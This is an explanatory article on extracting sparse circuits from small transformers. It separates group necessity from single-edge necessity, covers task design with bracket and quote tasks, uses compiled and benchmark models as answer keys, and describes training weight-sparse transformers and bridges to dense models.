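# Extracting Sparse Circuits from Small Transformers and Testing Whether Each Connection Is Necessary

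## What a circuit is and what it means for a connection to be necessary

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers believe carries out one particular behaviour. It is a concept in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by the computation inside it. For example, a network that completes Python code has to end a string with the same quotation mark that opened it, so it needs a double quote after `print("hello` and a single quote after `print('hello`. Some of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, must be used to detect the opening mark and apply that information several words later. Extracting the circuit means finding the part of the network that does this and removing everything else.

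Much of the difficulty in judging whether an extracted circuit contains the right connections comes from the ambiguity of the word "necessary". It can mean that the model fails when the whole circuit is removed, or that it fails when any single connection in the circuit is removed. Evidence for the first is only weak evidence for the second.

### How a transformer closes a string

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and computes a score for every token that might come next. Suppose the tokens so far are `print`, `("` and `hello`. The right next token is `")`, and the likely mistake is `')`.

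The first step, the embedding, turns each token into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. One coordinate of it is a residual channel. If *h* is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer first adds the output of its attention part and then the output of its MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron):

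*h*′ = *h* + Attn(*h*), then *h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′).

The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Since layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all layers pass information.

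Attention moves information from one token position to another. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that position *t* gives to an earlier position *s* is proportional to exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ₛ / √*d*), where *d* is the number of coordinates in each vector, and the weights sum to one. The head averages the values using these weights, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the stream at *t*. The query and key therefore determine where information comes from, and the value determines what information moves. In the example string, a head can carry the type of quotation mark to `hello` if the key at `("` matches the query at `hello` and the value at `("` encodes that type. Each coordinate of a query, key or value is called an attention channel.

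The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of residual channels, passes it through a nonlinear function and writes multiples of the result back. One neuron might respond to any opening quotation mark, which makes it useful as a key. Another might be positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, and so be useful as a value. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found nearly this arrangement in a model they trained at OpenAI.

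After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, which determine the token probabilities. Success can be measured by the logit difference Δ, which is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's, or by the task loss, which is the cross-entropy on the answer token. The task loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer, averaged over examples, so lower is better. If only two answers are possible, the loss on one example is ln(1 + e^−Δ). A model that cannot tell the two marks apart has Δ = 0 and a loss of 0.69. At Δ = 2 the loss is 0.13.

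### Nodes, edges and ablation

A circuit is a set of nodes and edges in a graph of the network. A node is a unit of computation that an experimenter can keep or remove, such as a neuron, an attention channel, or a read from or write to the residual stream. An edge is a connection that carries one node's output to another. Gao and colleagues count a neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one channel as three nodes and two edges. Each of their edges is a single nonzero weight. In coarser studies, a node is a whole attention head or layer, and one edge between two heads represents thousands of weights. How specific a claim about "each edge" can be therefore depends on how finely the graph divides the network.

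The basic experiment is ablation, which replaces the signal of a node or edge with one that carries no information about the present input. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the signal to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference dataset.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value it takes on another input, such as a string that opens with the other mark.

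A mask is a list of switches that records which parts stay in the circuit. Each switch *m* is 0 or 1, and the part it controls transmits *mx* + (1 − *m*)*a*, where *x* is the true signal and *a* is the replacement. Extracting a circuit then means searching for a mask with few ones and a low task loss. Gao and colleagues put their switches on nodes, so they keep every edge between two remaining nodes without testing it separately.

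### A short history

The term "circuit" comes from work on vision models by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who defined it in *Zoom In* as a subgraph of features and the weighted edges between them. They showed how an image classifier builds curve detectors from line detectors and cruder curve detectors. Elhage and colleagues (2021) extended this approach to transformers, starting with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLPs. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced by hand how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit for this task, called indirect object identification, has 26 attention heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm to automate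 the search. For a task of comparing years, it kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had already found by hand. These studies all analysed ordinary, dense networks. Gao and colleagues (2025) instead trained weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all weights are exactly zero, so that there would be fewer connections to analyse. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually.

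### Four claims about one circuit

Let *E* be the set of all edges in the model and *C* the set of edges in the proposed circuit. Let *L*(*S*) be the task loss when the edges in *S* are kept and all others are ablated, and let *t* be the loss above which the model counts as having failed. Gao and colleagues generally prune to a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% on the right answer. Calling a circuit "necessary and sufficient" can mean any of four different claims.

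| Claim | Edges left on | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | the circuit alone | *L*(*C*) ≤ *t* |
| Group necessity | the model without the circuit | *L*(*E* ∖ *C*) > *t* |
| Edge necessity inside the circuit | the circuit without one edge *e* | *L*(*C* ∖ {*e*}) > *t* for every *e* in *C* |
| Edge necessity in the intact model | the model without one edge *e* | *L*(*E* ∖ {*e*}) > *t* for every *e* in *C* |

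When the current literature calls a circuit necessary, it usually means group necessity. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a circuit as necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures necessity as the accuracy that remains without the circuit, and *MechRL* (2026) likewise ablates the circuit from the full model and checks for collapse. Gao and colleagues base their claim of "necessary and sufficient" on the same kind of experiment, in which they ablate all of a circuit's nodes together, leave the rest of the network alone, and observe severe damage. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), calls the connections necessary because "deleting these few edges causes the model to fail". This is sound evidence that the edges are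 necessary as a group, but a reader could easily take it to mean that each edge is necessary.

Good controls make it even easier to mistake evidence that a group of edges is necessary for evidence that each edge is. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the 20 top-ranked edges reduces performance to less than a tenth of its normal level in every model tested, that ablating other sets of 20 edges does no comparable damage, and that a search for a backup circuit finds no strong one. The paper concludes that the edges are "genuinely necessary". The controls rule out the possibility that deleting any 20 edges would have the same effect, but they don't establish whether the task needs all 20 of these edges or only three of them.

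### Two routes to the same answer

A hypothetical model shows how much the claims can differ. In this model, the type of the opening quotation mark reaches the end of the string by two routes. Route A has one edge from the opening mark to head A and another from head A to a residual channel at the last token. Route B runs through head B to the same channel, with two edges of its own. A single shared edge connects that channel to the logits. Each route adds 2 to the logit difference, Δ. With both routes on, Δ is 4 and the loss is 0.02. With only one on, Δ is 2 and the loss is 0.13. With neither on, or without the shared edge, Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss threshold is 0.15.

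If the circuit is all five edges, sufficiency and group necessity both hold, because the edges suffice and the model fails without them. But ablating one edge of either route raises the loss only to 0.13, because the other route still produces the answer. This is true whether or not the rest of the model is present. Only the shared edge is individually necessary, so group necessity implies neither kind of edge necessity.

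If the proposed circuit omits route B, the remaining three edges still suffice, at a loss of 0.13. The model still fails without them because they include the shared edge. Each edge is also necessary inside the circuit, where nothing can replace it. The circuit therefore passes all three tests despite missing half the mechanism. Only the fourth test, single-edge ablation in the intact model, reveals the omission. It shows that the two edges of route A are each dispensable, so something outside the circuit must be performing the same function.

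Extraction methods tend to produce this sort of half-circuit. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the term "OR gate" for a junction where either input is enough. They argue that the smallest circuit that best reproduces the model's output keeps only one edge of each OR gate. A search that rewards small size will therefore drop the other edge.

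Whether an edge counts as necessary also depends on the threshold. With the same network but a lower threshold of 0.10, one route no longer suffices, so all five edges become necessary both inside the five-edge circuit and in the intact model. A claim that an edge is necessary is therefore incomplete without the threshold, the replacement signal, the dataset and the other parts of the network that were running.

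This kind of redundancy occurs in trained models. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not usually copy the name began to do so. A part can therefore fail a necessity test even though the model normally relies on it. Barez and colleagues cite redundant pathways as one reason why circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

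The three necessity claims need separate tests because ablation can help a model as well as harm it. Wang and colleagues found heads that push against the right answer, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy circuit that breaks when it loses any one of three parts but works when it loses a particular two. If ablation could only do harm, edge necessity in the intact model would be the strongest claim and would imply the other two, since group ablation and single-edge ablation inside the circuit both remove the edge in question along with others.

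### Why small models and symbolic tasks

Most of the studies that can run such tests use small models and simple tasks such as closing quotes or counting brackets, partly because these tasks have one clear right answer. Python accepts only the closing quote that matches the opening one, whereas an English sentence can usually continue in several ways. In the task of Wang and colleagues, for example, GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time but gives it an average probability of only 49%. A person can also write down a plausible algorithm for these simple tasks beforehand. To close a string, a model could note the type of the opening quote, look back to that quote at the end of the string and copy its type. The researcher then knows roughly which parts to expect, and can construct inputs on which a cruder rule, such as always choosing the more common quote, would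 fail.

Size matters most for testing. The quote circuit that Gao and colleagues extracted has 9 edges, so it has only 9 single ablations and 512 possible subsets, few enough to test them all. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads and about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues had to sample. They removed the same heads from the circuit and the model and checked whether the two still behaved similarly. Results from random subsets, and from subsets chosen by the heads' supposed function, suggested that the circuit was complete. But a greedy search for bad cases found subsets where the gap between the two was as large as 87% of the model's original logit difference.

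## Choosing a task and a model whose answer can be checked

A task suits circuit extraction when each input has an unambiguous right answer and the different methods a model might use give different outputs on at least one input. The choice of model matters as much, because researchers specified the circuit in advance for some models, while for others they can only compare a hypothesis with the model's behaviour.

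### Designing the task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 next-token tasks for their Python models. Each task has two possible answers, and each example is a pair of prompts, one for each answer. Besides the quotation-mark task, the suite includes these five:

| Task | What differs between the two prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| `bracket_counting` | the list is flat or nested | `]` or `]]` |
| `set_or_string` | a variable starts as `set()` or as a string | `.add` or `+=` |
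| `while_return_true` | the line reads `while True` or `return True` | a colon or a new line |
| `enumerate_range` | the loop has two variables or one | `enumerate` or `range` |
| `with_open` | the name of the file to be opened | `'r'` (read) or `'w'` (write) |

If a circuit loses the one fact that differs between the two prompts in a balanced pair, it produces the same output for both, so its average loss is at least 0.69. Balanced pairs also rule out the simplest shortcuts. For example, `while True` and `return True` end in the same token, so a rule that uses only the last token must get one of them wrong.

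Some tasks are easier to check than others. Python's grammar determines whether a colon follows `while True`, but it lets a program open almost any file for reading or writing. The right answer to `with_open` depends on what file names usually suggest, and nobody can write the full algorithm for that in advance.

Choosing a pair of prompts requires as much thought about what they share as about how they differ. In `set_or_string`, the variable name changes from pair to pair but is the same within a pair. If an experimenter resamples each node from the other prompt of the pair, the nodes that carry the variable's name keep the same value and so look irrelevant. Gao and colleagues report that this kind of test misses the entire part of the circuit that copies the name to the final token. Resampling from a prompt with a different variable name would expose it.

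Tokenization can spoil a task in ways the text doesn't show. A bare quotation mark may merge with neighboring text in many ways, so the quote task uses `("` and `('`, which always appear as single tokens. In the nested-list task, a single `]` would be a reasonable continuation of `[[1, 2], [3, 4` if another row could follow. But this tokenizer treats `],` as one token, so a row followed by another would end in `],`. This makes a lone `]` unlikely and `]]` the right answer. With another tokenizer, the same prompt could be ambiguous.

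Finally, the task needs held-out inputs on which the intended algorithm and its likely shortcuts give different answers. For nested lists, the intended algorithm subtracts the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones. The model that Gao and colleagues examined averages an open-bracket signal over the whole context, which works on ordinary examples. They could make it close a flat list with `]]` by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list, and close a nested list with `]` by making the list very long. Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists. A test set of short lists without unmatched brackets would not have revealed these failures.

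### Nested brackets as a formal language

One version of bracket matching has an exact definition, which makes such inputs easier to generate systematically. A Dyck language is the set of correctly nested strings with *k* types of bracket. With two types, `[()]` belongs to the language and `([)]` does not, although each string has one opener and one closer of each type. The depth *d*ᵢ after *i* brackets is the number of openers so far minus the number of closers. The bounded language Dyck(*k*, *D*) contains the strings whose depth never exceeds *D*.

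More than one bracket can usually come next in such a string, because any opener is allowed until the depth reaches *D*. But at most one closer is valid, as *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out. The model's ranking of the closing brackets can therefore be checked against a single correct answer. With two bracket types, this is a binary task, and its prompts form natural pairs. For example, `([]` and `[[]` differ only in their first bracket, but the valid closer is `)` after the first and `]` after the second. A rule that always closes the most recent opener fails on `([]`, because that opener is already closed.

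*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build held-out sets for this task. The researchers trained small transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. They scored the models only on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket, which excludes the easy local cases. Their test sets contain familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets with different bracket types, patterns absent from training, and strings nested more deeply than those in training.

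Because the patterns were sampled at random, those that recurred were mostly short, and the longest string in the familiar set had 30 brackets. A drop in accuracy on new patterns could have been due to length, so Friedman and colleagues divided the new patterns into strings of up to 32 brackets and longer ones. The models were perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. An explanation of these models has to account for their errors at greater depths as well as their successes, so a circuit that matched brackets perfectly would be wrong.

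### A two-layer algorithm for finding the open bracket

Researchers can also compare a model trained on a Dyck language with explicit algorithms for that language. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) proves by construction that two layers are enough to generate Dyck(*k*, *D*) for any *k* and *D*.

Each token enters with its bracket type, an openness bit *o* (1 for an opener, 0 for a closer), and its position as the fraction *i*/*n*, where *n* is the length of the input. The network also needs 1/*i*. A start token with *o* = 1 comes before the string, so the network's running count *c*ᵢ equals *d*ᵢ + 1, where *d*ᵢ is the depth.

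In the first attention head, all queries and keys are equal, so each position attends uniformly to itself and all earlier positions. The value at each position is 2*o* − 1, which is +1 for an opener and −1 for a closer. The head outputs the average of these values, *c*ᵢ/*i*.

**Encoding the depth.** The first MLP uses 1/*i* to form the pair (*c*ᵢ/*i*, (*D* + 2 − *c*ᵢ)/*i*). Layer normalization, a standard rescaling step, then turns the pair into a vector *u*ᵢ of length one. Both numbers have the same divisor *i*, so the rescaling cancels it, and the direction of *u*ᵢ depends only on the count.

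**Matching.** The second attention head gives position *j*, as seen from position *i*, the score

20*D*² (*u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) + *j*/*n* + 2*o*ⱼ,

and attends only to the position with the highest score. The product *u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ is 1 if the counts are equal and smaller otherwise, and the factor 20*D*² is large enough for a match in count to outweigh the other terms. Among positions with the right count, openers gain 2 points, and the position term, which is at most 1, favours the latest. The winner is the most recent opener that still lacks a partner, or the start token if there is none.

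The string `([])` with *D* = 2 shows the steps at work:

| Position *i* | Token | Depth *d*ᵢ | Count *c*ᵢ | Average *c*ᵢ/*i* | Code *u*ᵢ | Second head attends to | Valid closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0.32, 0.95) | start | none |
| 2 | `(` | 1 | 2 | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | `(` | `)` |
| 3 | `[` | 2 | 3 | 1 | (0.95, 0.32) | `[` | `]` |
| 4 | `]` | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | (0.71, 0.71) | `(` | `)` |
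| 5 | `)` | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | (0.32, 0.95) | start | none |

The average is 1 at each of the first three positions, although the depth rises from 0 to 2. The depth therefore cannot be determined from the average alone, and a model that never corrects for position will make mistakes like those on the long Python lists. With the correction, positions 2 and 4 receive the same code because their pairs, (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), point in the same direction.

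At position 4, with *n* = 6 to include the start and end tokens, the scores for positions 1 to 4 are 73.7, 82.3, 74.1 and 80.7. Position 2 scores highest, so the last MLP reads the type of its bracket. It allows `)` and, because the depth is below 2, any opener. Position 4 scores close enough that an ordinary softmax would still give it about 16% of the attention. A trained model has to make its scores larger or leave some attention on other positions, so its attention may be less concentrated than the construction's.

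The start token matters because it gives the second head somewhere to attend when no bracket is open. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) found in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* that, with two bracket types, models without a start symbol broke down completely on long sequences, while models with one reached an accuracy of 58.82%.

The proof shows that such a network exists, but the evidence is mixed on whether training finds it. Friedman and colleagues' models resembled the construction, in that the first layer attended broadly and the second attended to the latest unmatched opening bracket. Wen and colleagues, however, found that accurate models typically lack that second pattern. The construction is therefore best treated as one of several hypotheses about how a trained model solves the task.

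Other algorithms can solve the same task. *An Algebra of Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Kang, 2026) analyses two networks that recognise strings with a single bracket type. One computes the running balance divided by position, and checks that it is never negative and ends at zero. The other handles depths up to two by matching adjacent pairs, then matching the nearest brackets that remain. A model trained on strings of depth two could have learned either method. The string `((()))` would distinguish them, because the running-balance method accepts it, while two rounds of matching leave the outermost pair unmatched.

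Testing on longer strings is a less reliable way to tell algorithms apart. Yao and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 700 tokens and tested them on strings up to twice as long. Models that received the position as a single number remained nearly perfect. Models with learned position vectors or the usual sine and cosine features failed, although they had done just as well at the training lengths. They had not been trained on the features for the later positions, so their failure is little evidence of how they match brackets.

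### Trained models

The simplest model to study is a dense transformer trained only on the task. Friedman and colleagues use models with two layers, one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 32 channels. The researcher controls the whole training distribution, can generate as many test strings as needed, and can retrain from other random seeds. But there is no known correct circuit to compare a proposed circuit against, and the proposed circuit can agree with the model on every test and still describe a different computation.

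A small language model trained on code is closer to the models that people want to understand. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on Python written by larger language models, partly on a 10-billion-token set of especially simple and repetitive code. Because the model does more than close strings, researchers can check whether a neuron that detects quotation marks in that task has the same role in the rest of the training data. This was true of some nodes but not others. A model trained only on quotation marks would pass this check automatically, because it has no other training data. The drawback of training on code is that researchers no longer control everything the model learns, and they still have no known correct circuit to compare their results against.

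### Models with a known circuit

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supply the answer key by running the process backwards. Tracr is a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. This one computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
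is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr first converts the program into a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It turns operations on single positions, such as the first line, into MLPs, and operations that combine positions, such as the other two lines, into attention heads. It then assigns these to layers and gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. On the input `xacx`, the first MLP writes 1 at both x's, and the attention head after it writes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 at the four positions. This is the same averaging as in the first layer of the bracket construction. The compiled model also contains an attention layer and an MLP that do nothing, which a good extraction method should leave out.

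The answer key describes the program as written, which may not be what its author intended. Lindner and colleagues print a checker for several bracket types that keeps a separate balance for each type and requires that no balance is ever negative and that all end at zero. The string `({)}` meets both conditions, so the program would accept it even though its brackets cross. If an extraction method recovered this circuit exactly, a researcher who expected the model to use a stack would wrongly mark the method as a failure.

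Compiled models are also unusually easy to read because most of their weights and activations are zero and no two variables share a dimension, whereas trained networks often store several features in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting program remained almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It apparently stored each token's target position as a single number, while the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. Even this restricted training made the original program an unreliable answer key for how the compressed model worked.

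Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train transformers to follow a known circuit while keeping their weights ordinary-looking. Their benchmark has 86 models: 85 follow Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. They assign each part of the program to an attention head or MLP in a new transformer. During training they repeatedly choose two inputs, run the network on the first, and give one assigned head or MLP the value it has on the second. They make the same swap in the program, and the loss penalises any difference between the two outputs. For instance, if the swapped variable were the type of a quotation mark and the two inputs had different types, the network would have to answer with the second input's mark.

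This procedure, called interchange intervention training, never swaps values in the parts that have no role in the program, so those parts can still affect the output. For example, if the target is 3*x* + 2, two such parts could add *x* and −*x* to the output. These cancel, so every swap in the assigned parts still gives the right result. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second loss, which swaps the value of an unassigned part and requires the network to still give the correct answer. They trained until the network passed both kinds of swap on every validation example. Without the second loss, some parts outside the intended circuit had large effects.

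The resulting answer key is coarser than Tracr's. It identifies which heads and MLPs matter but not which weights inside them do, so it can't be used to check whether a particular weight is necessary. An unassigned part can also still add a constant to the output. Swapping values between inputs does not reveal this constant, but setting the part to zero removes it and may damage the model.

### How far success on known circuits carries over

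Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that their models are realistic enough to be useful. For each of 11 tasks, they ran the extraction algorithm of Conmy and colleagues at various thresholds on a Tracr model, one of their own models and a normally trained one. They then ablated what the algorithm rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. The accuracy of their models tracked that of the normally trained ones more closely than the accuracy of the Tracr models did. They could also use the known circuits to rank extraction methods. On 16 models, the Conmy algorithm clearly outperformed a method that learns a mask over nodes (*p* ≈ 0.0004), a comparison that had been much less clear without known circuits.

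This supports using such models to compare methods, but gives weaker support for trusting the best-performing method on a new network. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", because a method may exploit their tidy layout. They add that a method might also fail on compiled models because it relies on properties that only trained networks have. Failure on a compiled model is therefore a strong warning, but it does not quite prove that the method would fail on a trained one.

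Tracr and InterpBench models may contain no redundant routes, which limits their use for testing edge necessity. Tracr does not add backup routes unless they are written into the program, and InterpBench training discourages them because a backup that restored the original answer after a swap would increase the loss. A method can therefore do well on both without being tested on the redundancy that makes single-edge ablation misleading. Testing for this requires writing a second route into the program and checking that the method finds both.

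## Training transformers with few nonzero weights

Sparse weights make compiled transformers easy to read. Gao and colleagues trained transformers to have sparse weights too, hoping that each behaviour would then use a circuit small enough for a person to follow.

### Why circuits in dense models are large

Each MLP neuron in a dense transformer reads from and writes to every residual channel. With 2,048 channels, each neuron has 4,096 connections, and ordinary training does not favor setting any of them to zero.

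A dense network usually has to represent far more concepts than it has channels, so it stores them as overlapping patterns of activity. This is called superposition, and it makes the network even harder to untangle. Suppose three concepts share two channels, and each concept is a direction in the plane at 120 degrees to the other two. A neuron that reads along concept A's direction receives 1 when only A is present and −0.5 when only B or only C is. If it ignores negative inputs, it detects A correctly as long as the concepts occur one at a time. When A and B occur together, it receives only 0.5.

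Overlap between concepts' representations does little harm when the concepts rarely occur together, but it makes circuits hard to isolate. Each channel carries parts of several concepts, and a neuron needs weights from many channels to pick out a single concept. A circuit for closing quotes therefore has to include channels and neurons that mostly serve other purposes.

A limit on nonzero weights discourages this kind of storage. Reading a concept in full takes 100 weights if it is spread across 100 channels, but only one if it has its own channel. Giving concepts their own channels requires more channels, so Gao and colleagues use networks with many more neurons and far fewer connections per neuron. The limit does not guarantee that each concept gets its own channel. In their more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread across several nodes that also had other functions,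 though much less than in dense models.

### The training algorithm

Every training step goes as follows:

1. AdamW, a standard optimiser, updates all the weights, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the procedure keeps the entries of largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction, and the rule also covers the token embeddings and the biases.
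3. The procedure spares a weight if removing it would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights.

A weight that is zero after one step can become nonzero at the next, because the optimiser still computes its gradient. To stay nonzero, it must become larger than the smallest surviving weight in a single update, because otherwise the procedure resets it to zero.

The network starts dense and becomes sparse gradually. If *s* is the final fraction of nonzero weights and *p* is the fraction of training completed, the fraction kept is

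1 − (1 − *s*) · min(1, 2*p*).

About half the weights are still nonzero a quarter of the way through training, and the network reaches its final sparsity at the halfway point. For their largest and sparsest models, Gao and colleagues spread the reduction over the first 80% of training. They also multiply the learning rate by 1/√*L*₀, where *L*₀ is the number of nonzero weights. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the learning rate is therefore about 32 times higher than in the dense network. Without this factor, reducing the number of nonzero weights gradually brought no benefit.

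The rule in step 3 is meant to prevent dead neurons, which never activate and so waste capacity. Gao and colleagues are not sure they would use it again. It raised the pretraining loss, and it may keep irrelevant neurons alive with a few weights each, which would make randomly chosen nodes look more interpretable than they are.

Activations are also sparse, though much less so than the weights. At each node location, such as the neurons of an MLP or the queries of an attention layer, only the quarter of values with the largest magnitudes stay nonzero. This limit applies to what each layer reads and writes, not to the residual stream. A moderate limit improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but a strict one worsened it.

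Gao and colleagues varied their settings between experiments, but most of their models look like this:

| Property | Typical value |
|---|---|
| Layers | 8 |
| Width (residual channels) | 2,048 |
| Size of each attention head | 16 channels |
| Longest input | 256 tokens |
| Vocabulary | 2,048 tokens |
| Nonzero weights | about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models |
| Active values at each node location | 1 in 4 |

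The training data include 10 billion tokens of simple Python and 25 billion tokens closer to the full range of Python code. Some of the smaller experiments used only the simple part. Gao and colleagues hoped that simple data would make interesting circuits appear in smaller models, but did not test this.

One part of the model stays dense, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. The table adds a score to each possible next token based only on the most recent token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs. It can't solve a task whose two prompts end in the same token, but it could still score one answer higher on both prompts, so a full account of the logits has to include it.

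### Circuit size, capability and width

To measure how sparsity affects circuit size, Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same pretraining loss on Python code. For each task, they used a learned mask to find the smallest circuit in each model that reached a target loss. They repeated this for a range of target losses and averaged the number of edges across tasks. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

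This figure counts edges, and the masks keep every edge between two surviving nodes. Ten residual reads and ten neurons have 100 edges between them in a dense model, but the same 20 nodes might have only 15 in a sparse one. A sparse model's circuit can therefore have fewer edges without having fewer nodes. The quote circuit has only 12 nodes, so circuits in sparse models can also have few nodes, but this one example doesn't show whether they have fewer than circuits in dense models.

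At a fixed total size, making the model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its pretraining loss. Widening the model while holding the number of layers and the number of nonzero weights (*L*₀) constant improved this trade-off, giving both a lower loss and smaller circuits. A wider model has more places to put the same number of connections. Specifying those places takes roughly *L*₀ log *N* bits, where *N* is the total number of weights, including zeros, so each doubling of *N* adds about one bit per nonzero weight. A wider model also has fewer connections per neuron.

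More training did not help in the same way. Additional tokens lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger.

Models with smaller circuits don't always score better on other measures of interpretability. Gao and colleagues also forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values and measured how much the task loss rose. If the loss rises little, an explanation of the circuit only needs to cover when each node is on, not how strongly. The results were noisy, but the loss generally rose less in wider models. It also rose less in models with more nonzero weights, even though those models tend to have larger circuits. Models with very few connections may do worse because they have to send more information through each one, using intermediate values. Some nodes in the nested-list task, for instance, have three meaningful levels: outside a list, inside one list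 and inside two.

### Why sparse models are expensive

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable capability. Graphics processors gain little from a network being 99.9% zeros if the zeros are in irregular places, because their fastest circuits multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. A program can either multiply blocks made up almost entirely of zeros at full speed, or skip the zeros and perform operations about 16 times more slowly.

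Training is also inefficient because the optimiser computes gradients and running averages for every weight, including those that are zero, and because finding the largest entries of each matrix takes considerable time. Dead neurons waste more computation. Gao and colleagues think all of these could be improved, but argue that scattered weights can never match dense ones in hardware efficiency, because even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra space to route each one individually.

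Size is a separate limit. Gao and colleagues report that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. For comparison, GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has about 124 million weights.

### Bridges to dense models

The circuits in a weight-sparse model trained on its own may not match those of any dense model. Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a sparse model to run in parallel with an existing dense one. A pair of maps, called a bridge, translates between the two models' residual streams before every attention layer and every MLP. An encoder *f* converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder *g* converts them back.

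Besides the usual pretraining loss, the training minimises three quantities:

- The translation error in both directions, which is the difference between *f*(*h*ᵈ) and *h*ˢ and between *g*(*h*ˢ) and *h*ᵈ, where *h*ᵈ and *h*ˢ are the dense and sparse activations at the same layer.
- The difference between the dense model's predictions and those of a hybrid that runs the dense model up to some layer, crosses the bridge and finishes in the sparse model.
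- The same difference for a hybrid that starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

Ideally, every mixture of sparse and dense layers would give the same predictions. With *L* layers there are 2ᴸ mixtures, so the training covers only those that switch between the sparse and dense models once.

The researchers ran two steering tests to check whether a node in the sparse model corresponds to anything in the dense one. Both tests used the same four-layer dense model, but each attached a different four-layer sparse model to it. In each test, the researchers extracted a circuit from the sparse model and chose by hand a channel that mattered for the task and seemed to encode a clear feature. They measured how much the channel's value differed between the two prompts of a pair and multiplied the difference by the channel's row in the bridge. They then scaled the result by a strength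 between 0 and 1 and added it to the dense model's activations.

For the quote task, they chose a channel that tracks the type of the opening quotation mark. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote and added the change that would give the channel the value it has in a single-quoted string. The model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. The other test used a channel that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which should end in a colon. On code ending in `return True`, moving this channel towards its value for `while True` made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, though the effect was weaker.

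The tests show that a readable channel in the sparse model can identify a direction that influences the dense model's answer. They provide little evidence about edges, because the dense model could respond to that direction through a different circuit or one much larger than the sparse model's. Gao and colleagues describe the work on bridges as preliminary.

### Factoring the weights of an existing model

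In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix *W* of a dense model by a product *AB* of two sparse matrices, rather than training a new model. This adds a layer of units between *A* and *B*, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. These units can serve as the nodes of a circuit.

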